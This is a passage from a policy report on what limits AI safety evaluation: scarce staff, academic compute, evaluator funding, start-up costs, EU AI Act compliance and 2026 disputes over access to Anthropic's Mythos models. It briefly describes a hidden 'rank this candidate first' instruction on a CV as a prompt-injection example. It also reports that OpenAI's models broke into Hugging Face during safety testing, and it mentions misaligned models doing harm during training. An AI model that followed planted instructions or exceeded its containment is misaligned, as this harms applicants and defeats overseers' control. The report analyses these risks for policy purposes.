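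This seems like good advice for a government with three people working on AI, since writing a clause costs much less than running a benchmark. But a small buyer may have little bargaining power. The former minister in GovInsider describes having to choose between a foreign company's proprietary cyclone-prediction model and no early warning at all. A government in that position will probably take the model, whatever the supplier refuses to disclose. Even a cooperative supplier can send test results that look impressive but prove very little, so the government still needs somebody who can evaluate them. UNDP's evidence also comes from participants in its own programme, and it is better evidence of what officials find useful than of whether their contracts have made any system safer.

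The shortage of people extends beyond AI. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0* (2026) found that weak coordination and "critical gaps in implementation capacity" were holding back digital services of all kinds in small island states. A new AI safety institute would compete with those services for the same few engineers.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

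Singapore is the obvious counterexample. It has only about six million people, but it has helped lead the Network's joint tests, and by 2024 it had red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it to find weaknesses). The Centre for Future Generations traces this early start to work on AI governance that began in 2019, several years before most governments thought about AI safety institutes.

So a small population doesn't rule out serious testing, but few small countries have Singapore's advantages. Its output per person is higher than Britain's, and it had existing institutions to build on. Even so, the International Science Council (2026) reports that Singapore has acute shortages of AI talent and relies heavily on foreign expertise, despite government training schemes dating back to 2017. If Singapore can't train enough specialists after nine years, a poorer country shouldn't expect to do so quickly.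 Hiring foreigners worked for Singapore partly because it is a rich city where many of them want to live.

The Centre notes that Singapore's institute also has to balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of AI. IMDA, the parent agency for the work, describes itself as an "Economic Developer" among other things. A small state saves money by putting its evaluators inside an existing agency, but the evaluators may then answer to officials whose main job is to attract the companies being tested.

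The United Arab Emirates has instead concentrated on computing and invested heavily in AI data centres, including a very large campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is developing with OpenAI and other American firms. A small country with enough money can buy chips, although it needs permission from the US government to import the most advanced American ones. These chips have not made the Emirates a centre of independent testing, and it is not among the Network's ten members. Most of the computing capacity is for building and running AI commercially, and a government would have to set some aside for evaluation and hire people to use it.

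The two cases lend some support to the claim that people are scarcer than chips. So does the ultrasound study described earlier, where the African hospitals were not held back by hardware. The claim is probably right for black-box testing, which needs skilled people to write the tests but only hardware that they can rent. It is less convincing for work on the internals of the largest open-weight models, where even a very good team can do little without a lot of hardware. The claim also leaves out access to closed models. In April 2026 Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, according to The New York Times. Other governments could not have gained access by hiring more people or buying more chips.

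### Does every country need an institute?

Perhaps most countries shouldn't try to have their own AI safety institute. CSIS argues that governments can achieve economies of scale by dividing up the research and avoiding duplication. It compares safety institutes to the US agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. A country that imports those cars doesn't need to repeat every test.

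This seems right for dangers that are the same everywhere. When British testers got a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax, the weakness they found mattered as much in Trinidad as in London. A second team repeating the work might catch a mistake, but a tenth would add very little. If all ten members of the Network separately ran the $1.34 million computing programme from the previous section, they would spend $13.4 million a year and mostly learn the same things.

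A small country can't rely on foreign AI testing as easily as it can rely on foreign crash tests for cars. Crash ratings are public, whereas the British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reasons to withhold details that could help someone produce anthrax, but a government that relies on its work may never hear about a problem that affects its own citizens. AI systems also behave differently from place to place, while cars mostly don't. A model that refuses to write a phishing email in English may write one in Kiswahili, and an institute in London has little reason to test for that.

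A small state therefore has a much stronger case for employing a few people who understand evaluations than for building an institute. They could ask larger institutes for results, judge whether those results apply at home, help the procurement office write its contracts and commission the occasional test that nobody else will run. At the $150,000 each assumed earlier, three people would cost $450,000 a year. Trinidad and Tobago could pay for that without spending a larger share of its economy on AI safety than Britain does.

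## What limits universities and non-profit evaluators?

Universities and non-profits employ many of the specialists that small states struggle to hire. But most academics have only a few chips to work with, and non-profits that test closed models get only as much time with them as the developer allows. Both also depend on a small group of funders, some of which have a stake in the results.

### How large is the compute gap?

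Most AI research runs on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences and found a median of four GPUs per paper. Academic AI researchers in a 2024 survey could also typically use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (cited in Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026).

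The newest figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 for hardware details. The median computing capacity rose almost fourteenfold over that period, to 1,248 trillion operations per second. This equals the capacity of four A100s, a type of GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020. So researchers have much faster chips than before, but not many more of them. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

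After adjusting for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that papers with company authors reported 85% more computing capacity than other papers. The real gap is far larger, because companies disclose little in conference papers about the machines that train their products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity rose by half every year.

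Universities also have very unequal resources. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. The National Science Foundation, a major public funder, accepted 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26%, so a researcher would need to write more than five proposals on average to win one grant, up from about four. This will be harder for somebody with a heavy teaching load and no proposal-writing staff than for a professor at a rich university.

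In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, more respondents said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by compute. But the researchers who ran the survey told AIhub that academics without much compute had already settled into fields that need little of it. A survey of the remaining academics won't find much demand for large-scale compute if everyone who wanted to run an experiment on a thousand GPUs has given up or joined a company.

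### What safety research can four GPUs support?

Four A100s have at most 320 gigabytes of memory between them. DeepSeek-V3, one of the open-weight models that METR tested, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A typical academic group therefore can't load the model at that precision, let alone retrain it, even though anyone can download it for free.

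The group could rent a bigger machine, with eight GPUs and enough memory, for about $17,000 for a month, assuming $3 per GPU per hour. Many research grants could cover that, but a researcher with no cloud budget would have to apply for the money first. For occasional work on a large open model, the main obstacle may be getting a small sum quickly.

Experiments on how training shapes a model are much harder to run. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing texts about dangerous viruses from the training data makes a model less useful to a terrorist. To answer this properly, the researcher must train at least two large models from scratch, one with the texts and one without. Research on this first stage of training, called pre-training, was the only kind that used significantly more GPUs in Hao and colleagues' data. Academics can run the experiment on small models, but the result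 may not hold for large ones.

Much useful safety research doesn't involve pre-training. About 85% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample were about running or adapting models that somebody else had trained, and Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular. With four GPUs, a group can look for internal signs of deception in a smaller model, or test how easily retraining removes its safeguards. It can also write benchmarks and find mistakes in other people's.

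Some work needs hardly any hardware. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 reports by developers with 248 outside sources on topics such as bias, privacy and labour. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, so anyone who wants to know about these effects has to rely heavily on outsiders.

More hardware also adds surprisingly little to a paper's influence. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, Chen and colleagues found that the fifth with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. This is encouraging for poorer universities, but the data cover only completed papers and so omit experiments that nobody outside a company could afford.

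Chen and colleagues add that the divide is increasingly about access to models and the budget to use them, as well as who owns GPUs. For pre-release tests of closed models, access already matters more than hardware.

### Days instead of weeks

Some evaluators now get only days with a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and together they quickly reach the limit on how much they can use it in a given period.

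Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks that take half an hour each, and the developer lets it run five at once. In three days it can run each task about seven times. If a failure occurs in 5% of attempts at a task, the evaluator has about a 70% chance of missing it. Two weeks would allow about 33 runs of each task and reduce that chance to 18%. A bigger grant wouldn't help, because the developer limits how many tasks the evaluator can run at once.

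Evaluators also lack money, and not only for computing. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, has been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million, about as much as the annual computing budget estimated earlier. One frontier developer replied that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. An evaluator that used the model this way would depend on a developer's model to create the test as well as take it.

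Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this. His explanation is convincing for the first two but less so for the cost of benchmarks, since a legal right to test models would not make software flaws any cheaper.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If a report leaves out a risk, readers may not be able to tell whether the evaluator ran out of time, had no interest in it or had agreed not to examine it.

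More time to test a model before release might still not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. To catch this, evaluators would have to work inside the company while it builds the model. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluations so far have been done without access to developers' live internal systems.

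### Who pays for outside evaluations?

The best evidence on funding comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about the abilities and safety of their models. It traced every evaluation in these reports to the organisation that ran it and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, developers had done 68% in-house, which leaves at most about 166 for everyone else, or roughly two per system card.

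The same outside evaluators work with several developers, and some receive money from companies whose models they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders chose evaluators at random, in which case a few would still back several by chance.

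This shows that the concentration of funding isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that the funders interfere. Few foundations care about testing AI, and one that does will naturally support several groups. Still, the concentration makes the field fragile, because many evaluators could suffer at once if a single funder changed its mind. It also makes it harder for an evaluator to turn down a developer's money, since there are few other sources of funding.

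The study can only map what evaluators and funders disclose. Its sample also depends on system cards, and developers write these and choose which outside results to feature. An evaluation that a company disliked may be missing, so the study is a better guide to the evaluators that developers work with than to everyone who tests their models.

Developers may soon pay for a larger share of evaluators' work, because an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety rules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that companies that can shop around for an evaluator will reward lenient ones with repeat business. It compares these evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate the securities they were selling before the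 2008 financial crisis.

Evaluators with independent funding can also have financial interests in the industry. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs benchmarks and tracks the industry, holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it gains slightly when the companies it studies do well. It discloses these investments, and their effect on any one benchmark is probably negligible.

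### Credits, gifts and self-censorship

Developers also support outside research with free accounts and usage credits. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten did not state how long the access would last, and seven reported nothing about its use or results. If a team's credits run out before the next model is released, it can publish a score for the current model but can't measure whether the problem is getting better or worse.

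Even free access may be hard to use. Lavinda won a workspace for 25 people at a US university whose policy required a review of all AI tools, including free ones. A request for approval received an automated ticket but no substantive answer in 18 days. This is one case, and the delay may not be unusual for a university, but some evaluators get less time than that to test an entire model.

Developers' ordinary terms of use also put safety research at risk, because they often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which the research may require. If the company suspends a researcher's account, the project stops. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", rules that protect researchers who do such work in good faith.

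The subtler worry is that researchers will avoid annoying a company even if it never asks them to. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* that academics who want to work on modern AI need data and computing that a few companies control. In her view, this lets the companies influence which questions researchers ask, much as the US military influenced university science during the Cold War.

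Such self-censorship is plausible but very hard to measure, because the evidence would be papers that nobody wrote. It doesn't have to make results look reassuring. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also an advertisement for its capabilities. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer might therefore report alarming abilities more readily than failures in the company's safeguards.

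### Nvidia's gift to British researchers

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It will provide $50 million worth a year for five years through British cloud companies that use its chips. Some will go to Imperial College London and to two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London, but most will go to other British researchers.

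The annual amount of computing is worth more than half the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. At the same assumed price of $3 an hour, it would keep about 1,900 GPUs running all year, which might be enough for some of the training experiments that can't be done with four. A five-year commitment is also much better than credits with no stated duration.

But the gift doesn't include access to closed models, so British academics who want to test them before release will still depend on the developers.

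Nvidia is a less awkward donor than the company under test would be, because a study showing that AI agents misbehave might embarrass Nvidia's customers more than Nvidia itself. However, Nvidia earns its money from chips, and it would lose a great deal if researchers persuaded governments to slow data centre construction. In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) and its partners announced that they would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with up to 120,000 of its GPUs. The 1,900 GPUs would be less than 2% of that number.

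The gift could influence research without Nvidia seeing a draft. The computing it provides is only for agentic safety and security, which probably excludes work on whether governments should limit large training runs or track AI chips. Allen and Taufer worry that academics who need grants for promotion will study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most. With $50 million a year available for one subject, some British researchers will presumably move to it. That may be good, since agents are a serious risk and few people are testing them, but a company that sells chips will have helped decide what British safety researchers work on.

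The British government also has a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that the country has no major AI developer and is seeking a leading role in evaluation instead. Britain's AI minister welcomed the gift. After five years, groups that expand because of it will need someone to replace the donated computing.

### Has funding changed the findings?

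One argument for accepting donated resources is that they pay for work that would not otherwise exist. FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems mentioned earlier, is an example. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 questions. If Epoch had refused the money, the benchmark would probably have been smaller or come later, and its users would be worse off.

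OpenAI's money did affect the benchmark, though. The company owns the 300 questions and can see the questions and answers for all but 50 of them. If its models did much better on the 250 it has seen than on the other 50, this would suggest that they had an unfair advantage. But 50 questions is such a small sample that, for a model scoring around 50%, no one could confidently rule out chance unless the gap was at least about 15 percentage points.

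For AI safety evaluations more generally, nobody seems to have compared the findings of evaluators funded by developers with those of other evaluators. Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison many times. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Funding may affect AI evaluations more or less than this, and the incentives are somewhat different, since drug companies want their products to look safe while AI companies may also want theirs to look powerful.

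A fair comparison would require both kinds of evaluator to test the same model with the same access. At present, that is realistically possible only with open-weight models and public products. The evaluators with the least reason to please a developer may never get to test closed models before release.

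## What limits start-ups?

A start-up can raise money from investors and charge for its work, so in principle it could do without the grants and credits that universities depend on. Its difficulties vary with what it sells. Testing companies such as EquiStamp sell evaluations or safety tools, and their most important customers are the developers whose models need testing. Product companies build products such as recruitment tools on another company's model, and have to make them safe without knowing much about that model.

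### A market with six customers

If all six AI companies that signed the September 2026 promise on outside evaluation hired the same testing company and paid it equally, each would supply 17% of its revenue. In other industries, Brundage and colleagues report, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A start-up with all six clients would therefore still fail the usual test, and one with only two or three equal clients would depend on each for a third to a half of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, but they cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients.

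Selling tests to other customers, such as banks and hospitals, might keep a testing company in business without making it any better at testing frontier models. A bank mostly wants to know whether its own chatbot gives customers bad advice, and testing for that shows little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus.

AI developers can mostly choose whether to hire outside evaluators, and when they do, their reports sometimes omit the evaluator's name. A start-up's best work may therefore do nothing for its reputation. Insurers could eventually increase demand by offering better terms to businesses that use audited models, but some have so far refused to cover AI risks.

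Testing the most capable models also requires good security. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios. A start-up that gives such a model hacking tools has to contain it better than OpenAI did. Developers will also want to protect their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks, and letting only part of the audit team see some material, on the developer's premises. A start-up with eight employees can't easily spare two of them for a month of on-site work.

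If a start-up publishes a damaging result, the developer might sue. Brundage and colleagues think that small auditors may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, because their potential liability is out of proportion to their fees. They suggest that specialists could work as subcontractors to large professional services firms. That would give a start-up access to a legal department and a bigger balance sheet, but the large firm would probably control the relationship with the client.

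The test materials can be expensive too. Twenty of the unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp needs would cost $1–2 million. If six developers shared that bill, each would pay roughly $170,000 to $330,000, not including EquiStamp's staff costs.

These flaws also lose their value quickly. If EquiStamp reports a flaw to the software's maker, the maker will fix it and later models may learn about it from the published details. If EquiStamp keeps quiet, it leaves the software's users exposed to anyone else who knows about the flaw. And if the model under test runs on its developer's servers, the developer may learn how the flaw works from a successful attack. EquiStamp might therefore have to keep buying new flaws.

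Some potential customers build their own tests instead. Cisco told Axios that it had developed an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them.

### Renting chips in 2026

Both types of company can avoid renting chips by paying a developer for each token, but their bills can still rise. Scogo, an Indian company that builds AI agents for IT support, told Mint that its monthly cloud spending had risen tenfold since September 2025 (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*). At least 40% of that spending was on tokens. Scogo had started running agents around the clock and had not allowed for this in its customer contracts. A second model that checks every input and output would add to such a bill.

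Companies that want to run an open-weight model or study its internals need chips, which became more expensive in 2026. Renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 per hour in March, up from $1.70 in October 2025, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). The annual cost of renting eight H100s therefore rose from about $119,000 to $165,000.

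Other data also show increases, but the sizes differ. Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, found that H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from Ornn Data, put the increase since January at 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. For the newer B200, Silicon Data's prices imply a rise of less than 20%, compared with 120% in Ornn's data. Ornn's figures are more recent, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

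Contract terms may be a bigger obstacle than price. Exame reports that Microsoft requires customers who want Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. At Silicon Data's prices, that would cost about $50 million. Microsoft can also withdraw access if the servers sit idle for a few hours. This is particularly awkward for evaluators, who may need a lot of computing in the week before a release and very little in the month after.

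A start-up may not be able to get chips at short notice. Exame describes waiting lists that affected even companies backed by Sequoia and other leading investors. Eight H100s are enough for a good deal of useful work, and a start-up can also go to a smaller provider or use older chips.

### Making someone else's model safe

Imagine a company with twelve employees that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, built on a frontier developer's model. It needs at least four things:

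- Filters on inputs and outputs. An applicant might hide an instruction to "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV, and the company should try to catch it before the model reads it.
- Adversarial testing. Staff try to trick the tool, and send it the same CV under different names to see whether the ranking changes.
- Logging. The company records each ranking and which version of the model produced it, so that it can investigate a complaint months later.
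- Incident response. Somebody has to be able to switch the tool off or go back to an earlier version, including at weekends.

Much of the safety software is free. ROOST, a non-profit that supports open-source safety tools, helped OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check whether text breaks a company's written policy. ROOST also supports Osprey, originally built at Discord, which helps staff spot and investigate abuse. Meta's Llama Guard can filter a model's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates some adversarial testing.

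These tools can be cheap to run. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, a draft hosted by Hugging Face, estimates that running a mid-sized model on one small GPU costs about $500 a month. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard should fit on such a GPU, although a busy service would need more than one.

A start-up that uses an open safety filter still has to write the policy, decide how many false alarms to accept and deal with whatever the filter flags. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard, but a start-up is unlikely to have that many examples. Attackers can also download an open filter and practise evading it.

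Even with good filters, the company doesn't know exactly what data the underlying model learned from or how its developer trained it to refuse requests. The developer may also change the model after the company has finished testing its own product. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

Start-ups that build on another company's AI model depend on that company for some safeguards. For example, since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has banned AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The law's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering content and detecting abuse. A start-up whose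 photo-editing app uses another company's closed model can filter content and look for abuse, but it can't clean the model's training data.

The Digital Omnibus gives product companies some help. If a company turns a general AI system into one that the EU considers high-risk, as recruitment tools usually are, the original supplier must provide documentation, known limitations and technical access for testing, and can now be fined if it doesn't. But suppliers have a large loophole, because the duty disappears if they have clearly stated that customers must not turn their system into a high-risk one. The law also requires a written agreement on information and access between the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, but a company with twelve employees will probably have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

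### What the EU's AI Act costs a small company

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. Several provisions help companies with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets:

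| Provision | What a small company gets | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments ("regulatory sandboxes") | Free priority access, and no fines under the Act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith | Countries have until August 2027 to open them, and the company still has to pay for harm to others |
| Assessment fees | Fees that reflect the company's size | The company still pays for the work needed to pass |
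| Paperwork | A shorter form for technical documentation and simpler quality management | The simpler quality rules exclude companies with certain corporate ties |
| Fines | The lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, instead of the higher | Authorities can still take the product off the market |

The sandbox and fee provisions come from the original Act, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's guide for small companies. The Digital Omnibus extended some of the benefits to companies with up to 750 employees and allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox. ACT, a trade association, welcomes this in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026), but adds that the sandbox's value will depend on the entry requirements. It would mainly cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, or that form part of a very large online platform,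 so most start-ups that build on another company's model would not qualify.

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021) contains the best-known cost estimate, up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system. Mueller based this on a study for the Commission by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS (2021) replied that its study had estimated €193,000–330,000 to set up a new quality management system (the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products), plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The €400,000 is presumably the top of that range plus one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400.

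The dispute was therefore mostly about which companies would have to pay. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left the quality system out of their estimate because they believed most AI companies already had one. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up with twelve employees. But the Commission also concluded, as Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes, that most small companies would not be affected because they don't make high-risk systems. Mueller's figure is a reasonable upper estimate for the minority that are affected, but a poor guide to what a typical small company will pay.

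In 2025, the German AI Association estimated the cost at about €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry opinion piece, cites this estimate as evidence against the Act. But the Act lets the makers of recruitment and credit-scoring tools assess their own systems, so many high-risk start-ups would not need outside certification.

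If the recruitment company has a turnover of €2 million and no quality system, the CEPS figures imply a first-year cost of 13–20% of its revenue. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the same cost would be less than 1%. For small companies, the maximum fine for breaking most of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. The recruitment company would therefore risk at most €60,000, less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of the cost of complying. The lower maximum protects small companies, but it leaves the threat of losing the product, or its customers, as their main reason to comply.

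The Digital Omnibus opened simpler quality management, previously available only to companies with fewer than ten staff, to all small and medium-sized companies without certain corporate ties. Since the quality system is the largest item in the CEPS estimate, this could save the recruitment company a lot of money, but how much depends on guidelines that the Commission has to write. Critics doubt that the 2026 changes will help much, which seems too harsh on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, and ACT points out that moving a deadline doesn't reduce the cost of meeting it. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticises the official estimates of savings as overly simple and one-sided.

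### Do the rules favour large companies?

The CEPS figures support the view that regulation favours large companies, because a fixed cost takes a much bigger share of a small company's revenue. Others see regulation as the best hope for start-ups that sell AI testing, which have few customers while testing remains voluntary. Both views can be right, depending on whom a law covers and whether it requires an outside test.

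Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits of large frontier developers, which bear the direct cost, and this gives testing companies customers who can't opt out. By contrast, the EU's high-risk rules let a recruitment start-up check its own work, so they impose a cost on the start-up without necessarily creating business for testing companies.

The EU does require outside assessment for some systems, such as certain medical devices, but only officially designated bodies can do it. Existing certification companies have an advantage because the Digital Omnibus lets them reuse documents from earlier designations, while a start-up would have to go through the whole process. ACT worries that there are too few designated bodies to handle the coming demand, so there may be room for new ones, or at least for subcontractors.

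Brundage and colleagues favour starting with government procurement, by requiring audits before public bodies buy frontier AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would create demand for audits without imposing the cost on every company. They also warn that requiring more audits than competent auditors can deliver would encourage corner-cutting. Testing companies therefore need time to grow before a mandate takes effect, and confidence that it will arrive on schedule. The EU has postponed its August 2026 deadline by sixteen months, so a testing company that hired staff for it now has to find them other work.

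## What happens when the developer or its government withholds the model?

An evaluator with enough money, staff and chips still cannot test a closed model unless the developer agrees. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who could test American models. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has a bigger budget than any similar body, could not test one of the year's most powerful models before its release.

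Most of the disputes concerned Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such a model is useful for both defending and attacking computer networks.

### April: Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not put it on general sale, because it thought the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

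The British institute tested the model and published its assessment within about a week. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency learned something about how the model worked from those talks but did not get to run any tests. The European Commission did not answer when Politico asked whether its AI Office had access. In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, while OpenAI had offered the EU its latest model.

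Anthropic made these choices itself, and it had no general legal duty to let governments test an unreleased model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. If it had, the company would have faced binding obligations.

The Decoder attributes the difference to expertise. The British institute had tested at least 16 models and had staff whom developers respected, while the EU had no equivalent. This probably explains much of what happened in April, but it can't explain why Anthropic turned away the same institute in September.

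Diplomacy may also have mattered. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

### June: an order from the Commerce Department

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, to the public. A few days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

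CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a shutdown for Americans. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A member of the House of Lords said the company had been given less than 90 minutes.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the authority for the order to a 2018 export control law. Legal commentators it cites believe this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. Until then, a foreigner's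 use of an American online service had not generally counted as an export.

The department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. By contrast, the Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, though the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect.

Customers lost models they had already built into their work, and they usually had no contractual remedy because Anthropic was obeying the law. The British institute lost less because it had tested both models before their release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords about those tests on 16 June. But the institute's staff were foreigners too, so any further tests would presumably have required a licence.

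The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it told Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, in a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. Lutnick also said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

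While the controls were still in place, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

This was a request, not an order. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out a licensing regime and promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But a rival had just lost its best products overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to comply.

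### September: American testers first

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had let American organisations, but not the British institute, test the model before release. A government spokesperson did not deny this and said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

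The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed in a letter that the institute lacked access to the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

It is less certain who made the decision. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that the government had some influence but does not prove that it told Anthropic to exclude the British.

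On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had gone further, with its Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

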